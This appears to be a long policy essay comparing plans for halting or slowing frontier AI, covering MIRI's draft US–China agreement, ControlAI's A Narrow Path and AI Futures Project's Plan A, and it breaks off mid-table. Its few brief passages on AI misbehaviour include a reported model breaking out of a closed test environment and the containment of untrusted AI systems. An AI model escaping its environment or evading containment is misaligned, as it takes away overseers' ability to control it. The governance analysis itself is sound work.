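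Money and attention should go to the critical path first, but cutting a year off the research would bring the finish forward by only three months, because the treaty would then be the slowest part. Either country could save the same three months by starting the research before the talks, which it can do without anyone else's permission. It would be a mistake to put off finding the chips, even though that work appears to have 18 months to spare, because chips get harder to find as they spread, and 12 months of work might become 24.

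Each stage also needs a condition that must be met before it begins. A date is a poor condition because a plan to start full inspections in 2029 would start them even if the inspection method had failed its tests. A better condition would be that inspectors from each country had caught nine out of ten forbidden runs that the other country staged for them at a test site. Both governments could see whether this had happened, and neither could meet the condition merely by declaring that it had.

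### Aiming for a waystation

A planner who is unsure about the final goal can work back from an intermediate position. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls these positions "waystations" in the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He distinguishes two acceptable outcomes, both of which avoid losing control of AI. People get the main benefits of superintelligence in "victory" but give up some of them in "costly non-failure". A global pause is a waystation because either outcome remains possible from there.

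Carlsmith understands MIRI's leaders to favour a pause followed by a second waystation, "enhanced human labor", meaning people with far greater abilities, perhaps through biological changes or detailed computer emulations of human brains. He also lists among the waystations AI systems that can safely do much of the work on alignment, far better methods for seeing how a model works, and a powerful coalition of states that takes the danger seriously. Planners can pursue several waystations at once.

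The case for waystations rests on not knowing how hard alignment is. Carlsmith treats that difficulty as fixed, but argues that people can get better at making more capable AI safe, judging how dangerous a given step would be, and holding back when a step is too dangerous.

The same uncertainty is a reason to prepare a way to stop AI development, as MIRI's off switch would. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this "building the brakes" and argues that strategies without brakes would not help if survival turns out to require restraint.

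Carlsmith says it should be clear why reaching a good waystation makes the rest of the path much easier. A reliable register of AI chips meets this standard well, because a halt, controlled development and a cap on chips all need one. A pause meets it less well if nobody has decided how to use the time. Carlsmith also warns against planning only for the worst case. Someone determined to keep the world safe even if a breakthrough let people build superintelligence on old phones could end up supporting a highly coercive world government.

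### *A Narrow Path*: national law first

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote *A Narrow Path*. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, introduced it in Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* as a plan for humanity to survive superintelligence and flourish afterwards. The order of the plan's three phases is easiest to understand by starting with the last. In Phase 2, people would develop powerful AI that stays under human control. This would take a long time, so Phase 1 would first build an international system stable enough to last until the work is done. Negotiating that system would also take time, so Phase 0 is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, before the system is ready.

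Phase 0 relies mainly on laws that countries can start passing now. starship006 (2024), a blogger who reviewed the plan, lists the four conditions that these laws should achieve:

- No AI system improves other AI systems.
- No AI system can break out of the environment in which its developers run it.
- No AI system is "unbounded", which roughly means that its developers cannot predict the limits of what it can do.
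- No AI system is generally intelligent enough to reach a superhuman level across tasks.

The ban on AI improving AI would block the most direct route to an intelligence explosion. The next two conditions would help people know what a system might do and switch it off. The limit on general intelligence would be a backstop, in case developers met the other conditions and still produced a system that was too capable.

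Depending on how lawmakers define its terms, a ban on software that improves AI could cover many harmless programming tools, so ControlAI applies it only to "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. This exempts most software but still covers almost every important AI product of recent years, because chatbots run on weights that developers find by optimisation. AI companies already use such models to write code, and under the ban they would have to stop using them to develop new models. starship006 considers the safety conditions fairly costly and expects the measures behind them to be unpopular.

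A licensing system would put the conditions into practice. Developers would need a licence for models above certain compute thresholds, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and be able to shut models down in an emergency. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, the campaign that followed *A Narrow Path*, asks governments to require companies to show, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities such as hacking. That is a high standard, since developers cannot yet reliably predict what a new model will do.

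Each country would also need a regulator. Several countries have set up AI safety institutes, and in its brief for national governments ControlAI suggests turning these into independent regulators with enforcement powers. *A Narrow Path* would let a regulator stop a training run, revoke a licence permanently, have individuals prosecuted and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

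If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, training a model of a given capability would take about 3.5 billion times less compute after 20 years. Regulators would have to keep lowering their compute thresholds, which would cover ordinary computers long before the 20 years were over. Banning AI from improving AI might slow this decline, but human researchers would continue to find better algorithms. The 20-year figure is therefore hard to believe unless governments also restrict some human research.

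Phase 1 would add international institutions to keep rivalry between states from destroying the national rules. A treaty would give its members common limits and a way to deal with states that defect. It would also create GUARD, a shared research project, and ban competing projects, so this phase resembles the "CERN for AI". Joining would bring states benefits as well as restrictions.

Like other plans that start with domestic law, Phase 0 can begin without foreign consent, but it cannot provide 20 years of safety unless every country able to build superintelligence adopts it. Governments would therefore have to start negotiating Phase 1 almost as soon as they began Phase 0.

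*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) also starts with national rules but introduces them more gradually. Developers would first assess the risks of large training runs before starting them, and then improve their security. Data centres would then undergo audits and report how customers use their chips. Finally, governments would decide whether a company could release a model. An international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would harmonise and monitor the national systems, and a separate agreement would control the spread of advanced chips. Belfield expects this to take years or perhaps decades. That is too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years, although risk assessments and better security would be useful even if the later institutions never appeared.

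### MIRI's draft: a coalition first

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 starts from an end state in which nobody trains a more capable general-purpose AI. To reach it, Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China limit both computation and research.

The draft caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP, which it calls the Strict Threshold, and sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that already exist when the agreement starts. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these are freely available. Nobody could recall the freely available models, but governments could still prevent large modifications to them.

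To get approval for a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to give inspectors access to all of the training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the data centre and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

The limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters follows from the limits on training. A cluster of that size running at half its theoretical speed would perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or have links faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than ordinary internet connections, so an owner could not escape the rule by spreading 100 chips around a building. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce.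 Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably those of 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

If research continued, better algorithms would soon make the cluster limit ineffective. At the threefold yearly rate, governments would have to monitor clusters of about five H100s after one year to get the same protection, and single chips after about two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. At the threefold rate, that much progress would take nearly two years.

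The draft therefore restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, training across many scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Officials would class each kind of restricted research as "Controlled", which governments would monitor, or "Banned". Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the dangerous research, so governments could interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Such tracking is more plausible for well-known researchers at large companies than for a gifted student.

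Two institutions would run the coalition. The Executive Council would set policy by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a change. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would coordinate inspections, track chips and decide which research to restrict. Its Director-General could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is a sensible way to combine speed with political control, although one member could still cause an urgent restriction to expire by withholding approval.

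Taiwan makes the coalition harder to form, because it produces most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest nuclear inspections as a possible model. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspectors under an arrangement that also involves the United States.

### The six stages in MIRI's Appendix C

Governments could not adopt all this at once. Appendix C of the draft describes six stages that might lead to the agreement and beyond it. Scher and colleagues present these stages as one hypothetical route and do not recommend it over others.

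**Stage one** starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, who would rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, banks, hospitals and elections. Both governments would start tracking AI chips and research, publish a limited part of their findings, and fund early work on verification. They would also sound out other countries about a coalition.

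**Stage two** would give each government a regular view of the other's AI programme. Senior officials would have secure lines to each other. Once a year the two governments would exchange confidential reports on the purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centre locations of their most important AI systems. The reports would leave out model weights and algorithms. Each side would also announce large training runs in advance. Other countries could volunteer similar information in a standard format, which would make it easier for them to join later.

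In **stage three**, the two governments would negotiate the first firm limits: the training ban, the concentration of chips in monitored places, and the research restrictions. They would also test ways to check how chips are used. Other countries would make their own safety commitments and invest in shared research facilities.

Stage four puts the agreement into force. In stages five and six, the world would use the time to prepare for superintelligence and eventually build it safely.

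Appendix C has no dates or entry conditions, so a planner would have to add them. The two governments might start stage three only after each had checked the other's reports against satellite pictures and found no large data centre missing. They might start stage four only after their inspectors had passed a test like the one with staged training runs. Strict conditions would make the later stages more reliable, but they could delay a halt until it was too late for the halt to work.

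Diplomacy in 2026 has not followed the order of the stages. The incident channel belongs in stage two, but the United States and China have not published the chip figures or made the cyberattack promise of stage one. This hardly matters for a communication line, since officials can call each other without knowing how many chips the other country has. It would matter for the yearly reports, because a government needs its own estimate of the other's chips to tell whether a report is complete.

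Delay also threatens conditions that already hold, such as the narrow supply chain for AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML makes all of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the market for the necessary memory. Inspectors can watch a supply chain like this much more easily than one with dozens of competing factories, but China is building a supply chain of its own.

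Another condition is that existing models are not dangerous. While this holds, inspectors mostly need to prevent new training. Once existing models can do much of the work of creating superintelligence, inspectors must also monitor how people use them, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder. They judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to require such monitoring. Negotiators would have to repeat that assessment for the models of 2026. If they found those models too capable, they would have to restrict the everyday use of AI that the draft is meant to protect.

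### One chain of steps, and what can start now

The steps below lead to a training ban that both countries can check. They combine measures from several parts of the MIRI draft, and each step uses the ones before it.

| Step | Lead time in the draft | Can it begin without an agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Each government tracks the AI chips on its own territory | None given | Yes |
| 2. Each government estimates the other's chips through intelligence and any voluntary disclosures | None given | Yes |
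| 3. Each government prepares secure sites and trains inspectors | None given | Yes |
| 4. The two governments test inspection methods together | None given | Partly: it needs consent but no treaty |
| 5. They agree on thresholds, rules and institutions | None given | No |
| 6. Owners register all clusters above the limit | 120 days, or up to two years for the smallest | No, although national laws could require it earlier |
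| 7. Inspectors monitor how the chips are used | Starts with the largest clusters on day one | No |

Steps 1 to 3 would be useful even if negotiations failed. The United States could use them to catch chip smugglers, for example. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Governments can also help by avoiding some actions, above all building secret data centres, which would later make the other side doubt every declaration.

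Step 5 will probably determine when the halt begins. Inspectors could cover most of the world's AI chips within days of the agreement's start, because most are in relatively few large data centres. But nobody knows how long it would take two governments to want a halt. Preparation cannot make them want one, but it can keep technical work from delaying them if a serious accident suddenly changes their minds.

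The draft also avoids making a halt depend on security features built into the chips, which could let inspectors monitor them remotely but would be slow to introduce. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that strong versions would take two to five years to develop, and they think that adding them to existing chips could take another one or two. A halt that depended on these features might therefore have to wait three to seven years. Scher and colleagues would instead send inspectors to the data centres and bring in the new features later. The drawback is that foreign inspectors would see more of each country's most sensitive facilities.

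Step 6 needs more work because its deadlines would let some clusters complete a forbidden training run before monitoring begins. In Appendix D, clusters with more than 10,000 H100s are monitored from the first day, those with more than 1,000 by day 10, those with more than 100 by day 100, and the rest by the end of the second year. These deadlines suit the smallest clusters in each group. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days to reach the Strict Threshold, and one of 100 would need 117 days. But a cluster of 900 could reach it in 13 days and might not be monitored until day 100. Training for the full 100 days would use about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. This would be more embarrassing for the coalition than dangerous, because models of this size already exist.

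The draft is inconsistent about the smallest clusters. Article V requires owners to register every cluster above the limit within 120 days, while Appendix D allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s. In 120 days, 99 chips could barely pass the Strict Threshold, but in two years they could reach six times that amount. Negotiators should choose the shorter deadline if the police can meet it, though Scher and colleagues' doubts about finding clusters this small suggest the police may not be able to.

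### National law or a coalition first

The two plans share many measures. MIRI's coalition would need national laws too, since each member would have to give a domestic agency the power to punish forbidden research. The United States passed a law of this kind in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The plans differ on whether a country should restrain its own companies before its rival has agreed to do the same.

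The best argument for going first is that a law is better evidence of intentions than a speech. In the assurance game above, both countries get −1.4 if they race. A country that restrains itself first gets 3 if its rival follows and −2 if it does not, so going first is worthwhile if the rival is more than 12% likely to follow. This threshold is low because the country risks only 0.6 points for a possible gain of 4.4. It would be much higher if the country could never recover its lead. For example, if restraint alone were worth −6, the threshold would be about 51%.

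Much therefore depends on whether a country can reverse its decision in time. An American law requiring risk assessments and chip registration would use up little of the roughly six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimate the United States has, so Congress could risk passing it first. A unilateral ban on frontier training would use up the lead quickly. Phase 0 as a whole is much riskier than its opening measures.

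National laws also produce the records and experienced officials that a treaty needs. A country with no chip register cannot give one to inspectors, and officials who have never examined a frontier model will struggle to negotiate limits on such models. But countries may write incompatible laws. If American and Chinese regulators counted FLOP differently, a training run could be legal in one country and forbidden in the other. A coalition can settle such details at the start, as the MIRI draft does with a single rule for counting operations at different levels of precision.

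The regulators ControlAI proposes may also be hard to reproduce in China. *A Narrow Path* calls for them to be independent of politicians, which a one-party state is unlikely to permit. Supervision could still be effective without that independence. China's nuclear authorities belong to ministries under Party control, yet they work with IAEA inspectors. A coalition could ask China for competent regulators and access for inspectors without asking it to change how it is governed.

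The main advantage of starting with a coalition is that neither country has to trust the other to follow, because both would give up frontier training on the same day, with inspectors in place. The disadvantage is that the coalition can move only as fast as the more reluctant government. But strict US federal laws do not look much more likely than a treaty, given Trump's stated opposition to global regulation and to anything that would stifle AI.

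Neither plan has the political support it needs, and Scher and colleagues admit this about theirs. ControlAI reports that senior politicians have backed its campaigns and that it has drafted bills for Britain and the United States, but these drafts are still far from becoming law.

Governments could combine the two orders. Each could pass the less demanding measures now, including chip registration, risk assessments and stronger security, and prepare a ban on frontier training that takes effect only when the other country's ban does. Many treaties similarly enter into force only after a certain number of states have ratified them. With a conditional ban, a country could show that it was serious without giving up its lead. The two governments would still have to agree on how to verify each other's bans, so they would need joint inspection tests before either ban could take effect.

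## AI 2040: Plan A, a US–China agreement planned year by year

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a story that runs from 2027 to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as verification and economics. It includes dates, which Appendix C of the MIRI draft lacks. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the story assumes that the United States always chooses well, while every other country follows its own interests and tries to thwart the United States when that serves those interests.

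Under this rule, Plan A recommends that an American president offer an agreement, without predicting that one will, and claims that a self-interested Chinese government would plausibly sign it. Kokotajlo calls this format "scenario scrutiny" and discussed the thinking behind it on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. It tests a policy by writing out what would happen if governments adopted it. A policy paper can propose that inspectors monitor data centres, but a story also has to cover the months before their equipment is ready.

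The authors do not expect Plan A to happen. In a late July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that they put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, between about 5% and 20%. Even if governments carry out the plan, he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compared to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

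### From crisis to agreement

| Date | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | AI agents improve but still need human managers. AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 election |
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to pause, and begin to register and move their chips |
| January 2030 | Companies resume training more capable models under a joint ceiling |
| 2032–2033 | Output grows by about 85% a year. Governments cap robots and compute, and start paying citizens a dividend |
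| Mid-2030s | The ceiling stops rising once AI matches top human experts |
| 2036–2037 | Only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs |
| 2040 | Superintelligence arrives |

The crisis comes from several frightening demonstrations of what AI can do. *Introducing Plan A* calls these "Mythos moments", after an Anthropic model that broke out of a closed test environment when researchers told it to try. By 2029 the American government realises that it cannot control the situation while the race continues.

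The new president has five options. Under Plan D, for "default", the companies race through an intelligence explosion. Plan C adds regulation, but only as much as the American lead of a few months over China allows. Plan B gains more time by sabotaging Chinese AI. Plan S shuts development down, and Plan A is the verified agreement. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in the group's short versions of Plans B, C and D, the president also tries to negotiate, but the talks fail because the United States will not let China check whether it is complying.

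In Plan A the president accepts those checks, and China signs. Its leaders share the American fears, and because they know they are losing, an enforced tie suits them. They also benefit immediately, because the agreement opens American training methods to everyone. The agreement locks in the United States' advantage in compute. Kokotajlo has no strong view on the exact terms and expects the two governments to trade concessions.

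The timeline is optimistic by his own standards. He told 80,000 Hours that AI would probably develop somewhat faster than in the story, and his median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. On that forecast, there is about an even chance that an intelligence explosion will be possible before the next president, whom the plan relies on to prevent it, takes office in January 2029.

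### Finding the chips and pausing

Each government expects the other to cheat, so the agreement begins with controls on hardware. Both governments order the few companies that design or make advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia, TSMC and China's Huawei, to sell only to licensed customers, and they send inspectors to check that the companies comply. *Introducing Plan A* describes this as a tighter version of existing restrictions, with China taking part in the checks.

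Chips that companies have already bought take more work to track. Most are in large data centres that are hard to hide, and officials trace the rest through the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers. The two countries then move the chips into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors check that the monitoring equipment works and that nobody has tampered with it. Other auditors at the chip factories check that new chips also go to whitesites.

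The first installations of the equipment would cost less than $10 billion in total, according to 80,000 Hours, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Time is a tighter constraint than money, because *Introducing Plan A* expects the technology to take one to two years to get ready and the pause lasts only about one. If engineers started when the leaders signed in early 2029 and needed two years, monitored training could not resume until early 2031. The January 2030 date therefore depends on work that begins before any agreement. Alexander says he has recently recommended grants to organisations developing the technology.

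*Total research transparency would be nice*, a favourable review, describes the sequence as a crude, rushed stopgap deal that grows into a mature regime. The first year might be crude, but a pause needs less monitoring than the controlled development that follows it.

### A ceiling that both countries raise

In the story, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek resume training more capable models in January 2030. Without an agreement, the models would have reached the level of top human experts that year, but under the ceiling they take until the mid-2030s. People everywhere can use the models.

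Kokotajlo ranks "total research transparency" as the second most important rule, after preventing an intelligence explosion. Companies must publish what happens in their training data centres, including the design of their models and how they train and align them. Data centres that serve customers remain private. Companies also keep model weights private, so that terrorists cannot take a model and remove its training to refuse dangerous requests.

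Publication is meant to let outside scientists look for dangerous practices, foreign regulators check whether a company is keeping to the rules, and voters find out what values a company has given its AI. It is also meant to weaken the incentive to race for better algorithms, since no company could keep a new algorithm secret for long and others would catch up. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that, as a fallback, he would be very happy with several independent auditors who could check companies' answers against the underlying records. The public would then have to trust the auditors to be honest and competent.

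Transparency makes the ceiling harder to maintain, because a published algorithm also helps anyone breaking the rules. The governments therefore try to make most progress come from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, since a secret laboratory can easily copy an algorithm but not a data centre. They also want publicly released models to be bad at AI research, so the ceiling is more complicated than a single score that regulators could raise by a few points each year.

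Each country regulates its own companies while the others monitor it, and there is no world regulator. The United States and China consult other governments from the start, and within a year or two most major countries have joined what the story calls the Consortium. *Introducing Plan A* treats their entry as a generous gesture that is not strictly necessary. Kokotajlo disagrees, and told 80,000 Hours that the agreement cannot stay bilateral, because other countries will build AI too and large parts of the chip supply chain lie outside the United States and China. He seems right, because the Netherlands and Taiwan could each do a great deal to undermine the controls on new chips.

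In the mid-2030s the Consortium stops raising the ceiling on AI capabilities. Companies can still run more copies of their models, but they cannot make them more capable. Throughout these years, the plan relies on containing AI systems that nobody fully trusts. The systems work on alignment research, among other things, during the pause, and in 2040 people are confident enough to hand some authority to AI. The pause has no fixed end, and governments could extend it if the research went badly. One of the plan's authors, replying to a reader of AI Futures Project's announcement, conceded that making AI good enough at philosophy for this work may be very difficult, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully.

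### Why the plan does not go slower

*Introducing Plan A* gives four reasons to resume in 2030 despite the danger of haste. The agreement could collapse, and a hidden project could eventually catch up, so both governments should get what they want from the agreement before either happens. Better chips and algorithms might also one day let people build something dangerous with the hardware of a university department, which inspectors could not reliably find. Governments could delay that day for a while with little sacrifice, but to prevent it they might have to impose authoritarian controls on ordinary computing or hold back the whole economy.

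The fourth reason is that AI might protect people from other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. These risks add up during a delay, while the risk from AI falls. Alexander thinks this reason alone would allow a somewhat longer delay than the others, but still decades rather than centuries.

Some invented numbers show how a planner might balance these risks. Suppose superintelligence would bring a 40% risk of catastrophe if companies built it immediately, and careful research halves this risk every four years. Suppose also that each year of delay adds one percentage point of risk from other sources, including the collapse of the agreement. The first year of delay removes more than six points of AI risk, so it is worthwhile. The eleventh removes 1.1 points and the twelfth just under one, so the planner should stop waiting after eleven years. If the other sources added three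 points a year, the planner should stop after five.

Slower research does not necessarily justify a longer delay. If the risk halved only every twenty years, the best delay in this example would be about nine years, and 29 points of AI risk would remain. Someone who expects progress this slow would do better to look for a more stable agreement or a more productive kind of research. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed using a long halt to raise human intelligence across the population. A co-author of the plan replied that this was almost impossible within 30 years, and that smarter people might build superintelligence faster.

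Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the group's modelling put the optimal length of the pause fairly close to ten years, and that ten was also a round number. He would lengthen the pause if alignment research disappointed or society seemed too unsettled, and shorten it if the research went very well or the agreement looked ready to break. That last condition is troubling because a new administration could force everyone to hurry by threatening to leave the agreement, whether or not the AI was safe.

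### Sharing the gains and limiting growth

Although the scenario describes a slowdown, its economy grows faster than any in history. AIs at the level of top experts are like a new population of workers that grows as fast as factories can make chips and robots, doubling once or twice a year. At first these workers can do only desk jobs. Robots later let them do physical work too, and once AI workers outnumber human workers, the whole economy grows at roughly the same rate as the AI workforce. In AI Futures Project's economic model, world output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s.

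Growth like this could start another race. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years, and China might expect to lose any later conflict. Advanced industry could also give someone the means to make new weapons. The Consortium therefore confines AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, which all its members can monitor much as they monitor data centres, and it limits the number of robots and chips.

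*AI 2040* sets generous limits, letting production of robots and compute grow fourfold a year, although Kokotajlo described the cap to 80,000 Hours as roughly one doubling a year. In 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots, and demand is so high that a permit for one costs around $200,000. Companies can trade the permits, and the government gives the proceeds from selling them to its citizens. Selling 80 million permits at that price would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for every American.

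In *Introducing Plan A*, the citizen's dividend starts at $25,000 a year per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. *Buying Into the Singularity*, an investment podcast that interviewed two of the plan's authors, gives $1 million a year, rising to $10 million by 2040. These sums are adjusted for extreme deflation and are unreliable. Going from $25,000 to $1.6 million in two years requires an eightfold rise each year, several times faster than the economy grows in the story. The basic claim doesn't require sums this large, because if output grew 200-fold, a government could make all its citizens rich with a small share of it.

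The dividend also has a political purpose. Kokotajlo worries that governments will care less about people whose work they no longer need, and thinks spreading income would let those people keep some influence. But people have less influence through a payment the government can stop than through work the government depends on. The plan also includes AI advisers to help voters understand what politicians are doing and, eventually, lie detector tests that voters can ask politicians to take. Kokotajlo admits that rulers could instead use lie detectors to find and remove disloyal officials.

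Other countries receive data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the new wealth. The size of each share is probably harder to agree on than the principle of sharing, and the same is true of the limits on robots. China leads in industrial robots, so it would object to the same limit for every country. Limits per person would allow China about four times as many robots as the United States, and limits based on existing numbers would preserve China's lead. The governments have until the early 2030s to agree on the limits, but each robot will be worth more by then.

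### Who decides when the governments disagree

Critics have concentrated on what happens inside the agreement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an episode from 2031 in which a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills on the job and would be enormously valuable commercially. But regulators approve models by studying them before release, and those tests mean little if a model keeps changing afterwards. Chinese regulators are content with this, but the Americans are alarmed, and the US president calls Xi. After heated bargaining and threats, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. More generally, the Consortium bans a practice when most nations, weighted by bargaining power, think it is unsafe.

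The critic objects that countries sign agreements to avoid settling each dispute by a contest of strength. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure that is supposed to give different results from such a contest. A procedure like this may also be hard to add to the plan, because the United States and China can deadlock if they are the only judges, and neither will want to give other countries the deciding vote.

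One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He added that transparency and mutual deterrence would improve on the present situation even if governments handled each case as it came. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo said he expects hundreds of Chinese and American officials to be in constant contact, as American and Soviet staff were, despite distrust and spying, when their countries fought Germany together.

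The reply is a stronger argument for living under the agreement than for signing it. The critic points out that each government would be giving its main rival the means to cripple its economy, and that each would want to know before signing how the two would settle lesser disputes. The wartime comparison is also weaker than it looks, because Washington and Moscow shared an enemy that was already fighting them both, whereas in Plan A many officials will doubt that the danger exists.

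A default rule could fill part of the gap. The ceiling could stay in place until both governments agree to raise it, and companies could use a new training method only after both had approved it, as in the MIRI draft's list of approved techniques. Deadlock would then be safe, and the 2031 dispute would end with continual learning still forbidden. But each country would gain a veto over the other's industry and might use it to protect its own companies. An appeal to a technical panel with a short deadline might limit this abuse without removing the veto.

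The critic also asks why the Consortium keeps deciding wisely. It pauses at the right level and keeps dangerous methods out of use. This is seriously inconsistent with the plan's own rule, under which only the United States can be assumed to act wisely and other governments follow their interests. An institution that weighs votes by power will follow the interests of the powerful. The story shows that the Consortium could make good decisions but gives little reason to think it would.

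Reviewers also doubt that China would want to join. The critic puts the American lead at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in many other industries. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in a consortium that exposes their research and limits the Party's power. An author replied to the critic that if China were catching up, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement.

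### Privacy and the power to watch

Customers would have little privacy under the plan, although Kokotajlo says they would keep it. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve customers with a firm guarantee that nobody stores their conversations. Another 100 million would offer a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and 100 billion would offer none. At full scale, about a millionth of this computing capacity would be fully private. The monitoring equipment would make it technically easy for a government to read conversations on the rest, and people could not avoid this by running advanced models at home, because the plan bans new ones with freely available weights. By then, most business and political work would pass through these machines.

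The author who replied said that the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private capacity and without the ban on open weights. He also argued that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, where fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. The concession is welcome, but the more private machines there are, the more the agreement depends on equipment that lets inspectors check, without reading customers' conversations, whether a machine is serving customers or doing forbidden research.

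Another participant in the discussion argued more generally that for any plan that spreads power, the governments in charge would always prefer a similar plan without the safeguards. For example, the United States and China could agree to monitor each other's data centres but drop the privacy rules. This argument is slightly overstated, since governments do sometimes accept limits imposed by courts or voters. Still, Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop the two countries from cheating each other, but almost none to make either government keep its commitments to its own citizens.

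### Secret research, nationalisation and the order of steps

Some readers want the plan to restrict ideas as well as chips. One commented on AI Futures Project's announcement that publishing everything would help someone find an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware, and proposed treating AI research like secret weapons research. An author replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, though he was open to stricter rules if governments wanted them and someone could reduce the drawbacks. Another participant added that if only American and Chinese officials knew such an algorithm, each government could run it in secret, and the agreement would last only as long as both were too frightened to try.

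A member of Lightcone, whose staff spent months helping with the plan, would change its main mechanism. His "Plan A*" would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, which he thinks might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. He ranks it among about five plans that can compete with the published one. The author who answered the proposal for secrecy said that Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

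The plan gives less attention to American politics than to China because it is built on the assumption that the United States will choose well. A reader of AI Futures Project's newsletter doubts that the government would leave such dangerous technology in private hands. He argues that candidates would compete to offer the simplest answer to an unpopular industry, and that taking over the AI companies is simpler than negotiating with China. He points to the Defense Production Act, which gives the president wide powers over industry, and to past nationalisations. A nationalised industry could still join an agreement, but a president who controlled every American laboratory could more easily drop the transparency meant to restrain presidents. *Additional research for Plan A*, by a member of the group, lists American governance among the subjects the authors are especially uncertain about.

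Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the first step. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of the July interview. An early rule might require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. He argues that Chinese companies build largely on American advances, so slowing the Americans would slow them too. In the published story, analysts persuade the president that China would instead carry on alone and overtake the United States. If Kokotajlo's newer view is right, a cautious president could begin before China had agreed to anything, but doing so would use up a lead of only months if the analysts are right.

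## Finding the likeliest failure points

AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. To decide what to work on, planners also need to know which steps are most likely to fail. Better inspection equipment, for example, is essential for catching a secret laboratory, but if China refuses to sign, it helps only by making signing more attractive. Planners have several methods for finding the weak steps, mostly from military and business planning, and each misses things that another might catch.

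### Assumptions, premortems and scenarios

Assumption-based planning began as a tool for the American military. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* describes how to apply it to an existing plan. Planners list what the plan takes for granted and pick out the assumptions that are both "load-bearing", meaning the plan's success depends heavily on them, and vulnerable to events. For each one they choose a signpost, an event or threshold that would show the assumption was failing. They then look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. If someone plans to drive to dinner in an unreliable car, taking it to a garage is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action.

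A plan can survive a false assumption if little depends on it. Military Strategy Magazine's *Assumptions a fatal oversight* gives two examples from the Iraq war. The American-led coalition expected a force of Iraqi exiles to help with security. This proved wrong but hardly mattered, because the force had fewer than 1,000 members. The coalition also expected Iraq's police and bureaucrats to stay at their posts. They didn't, which left hundreds of thousands of essential jobs to fill.

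AI Futures Project makes the same distinction about Plan A. In the story, governments are confident by January 2030 that nobody can steal the models' weights. The plan depends to some extent on their eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible, but it doesn't depend on the date, since they could stay paused until they were confident.

A list for the main negotiated plans might begin like this:

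| Assumption | Plans that rest on it | Possible signpost |
|---|---|---|
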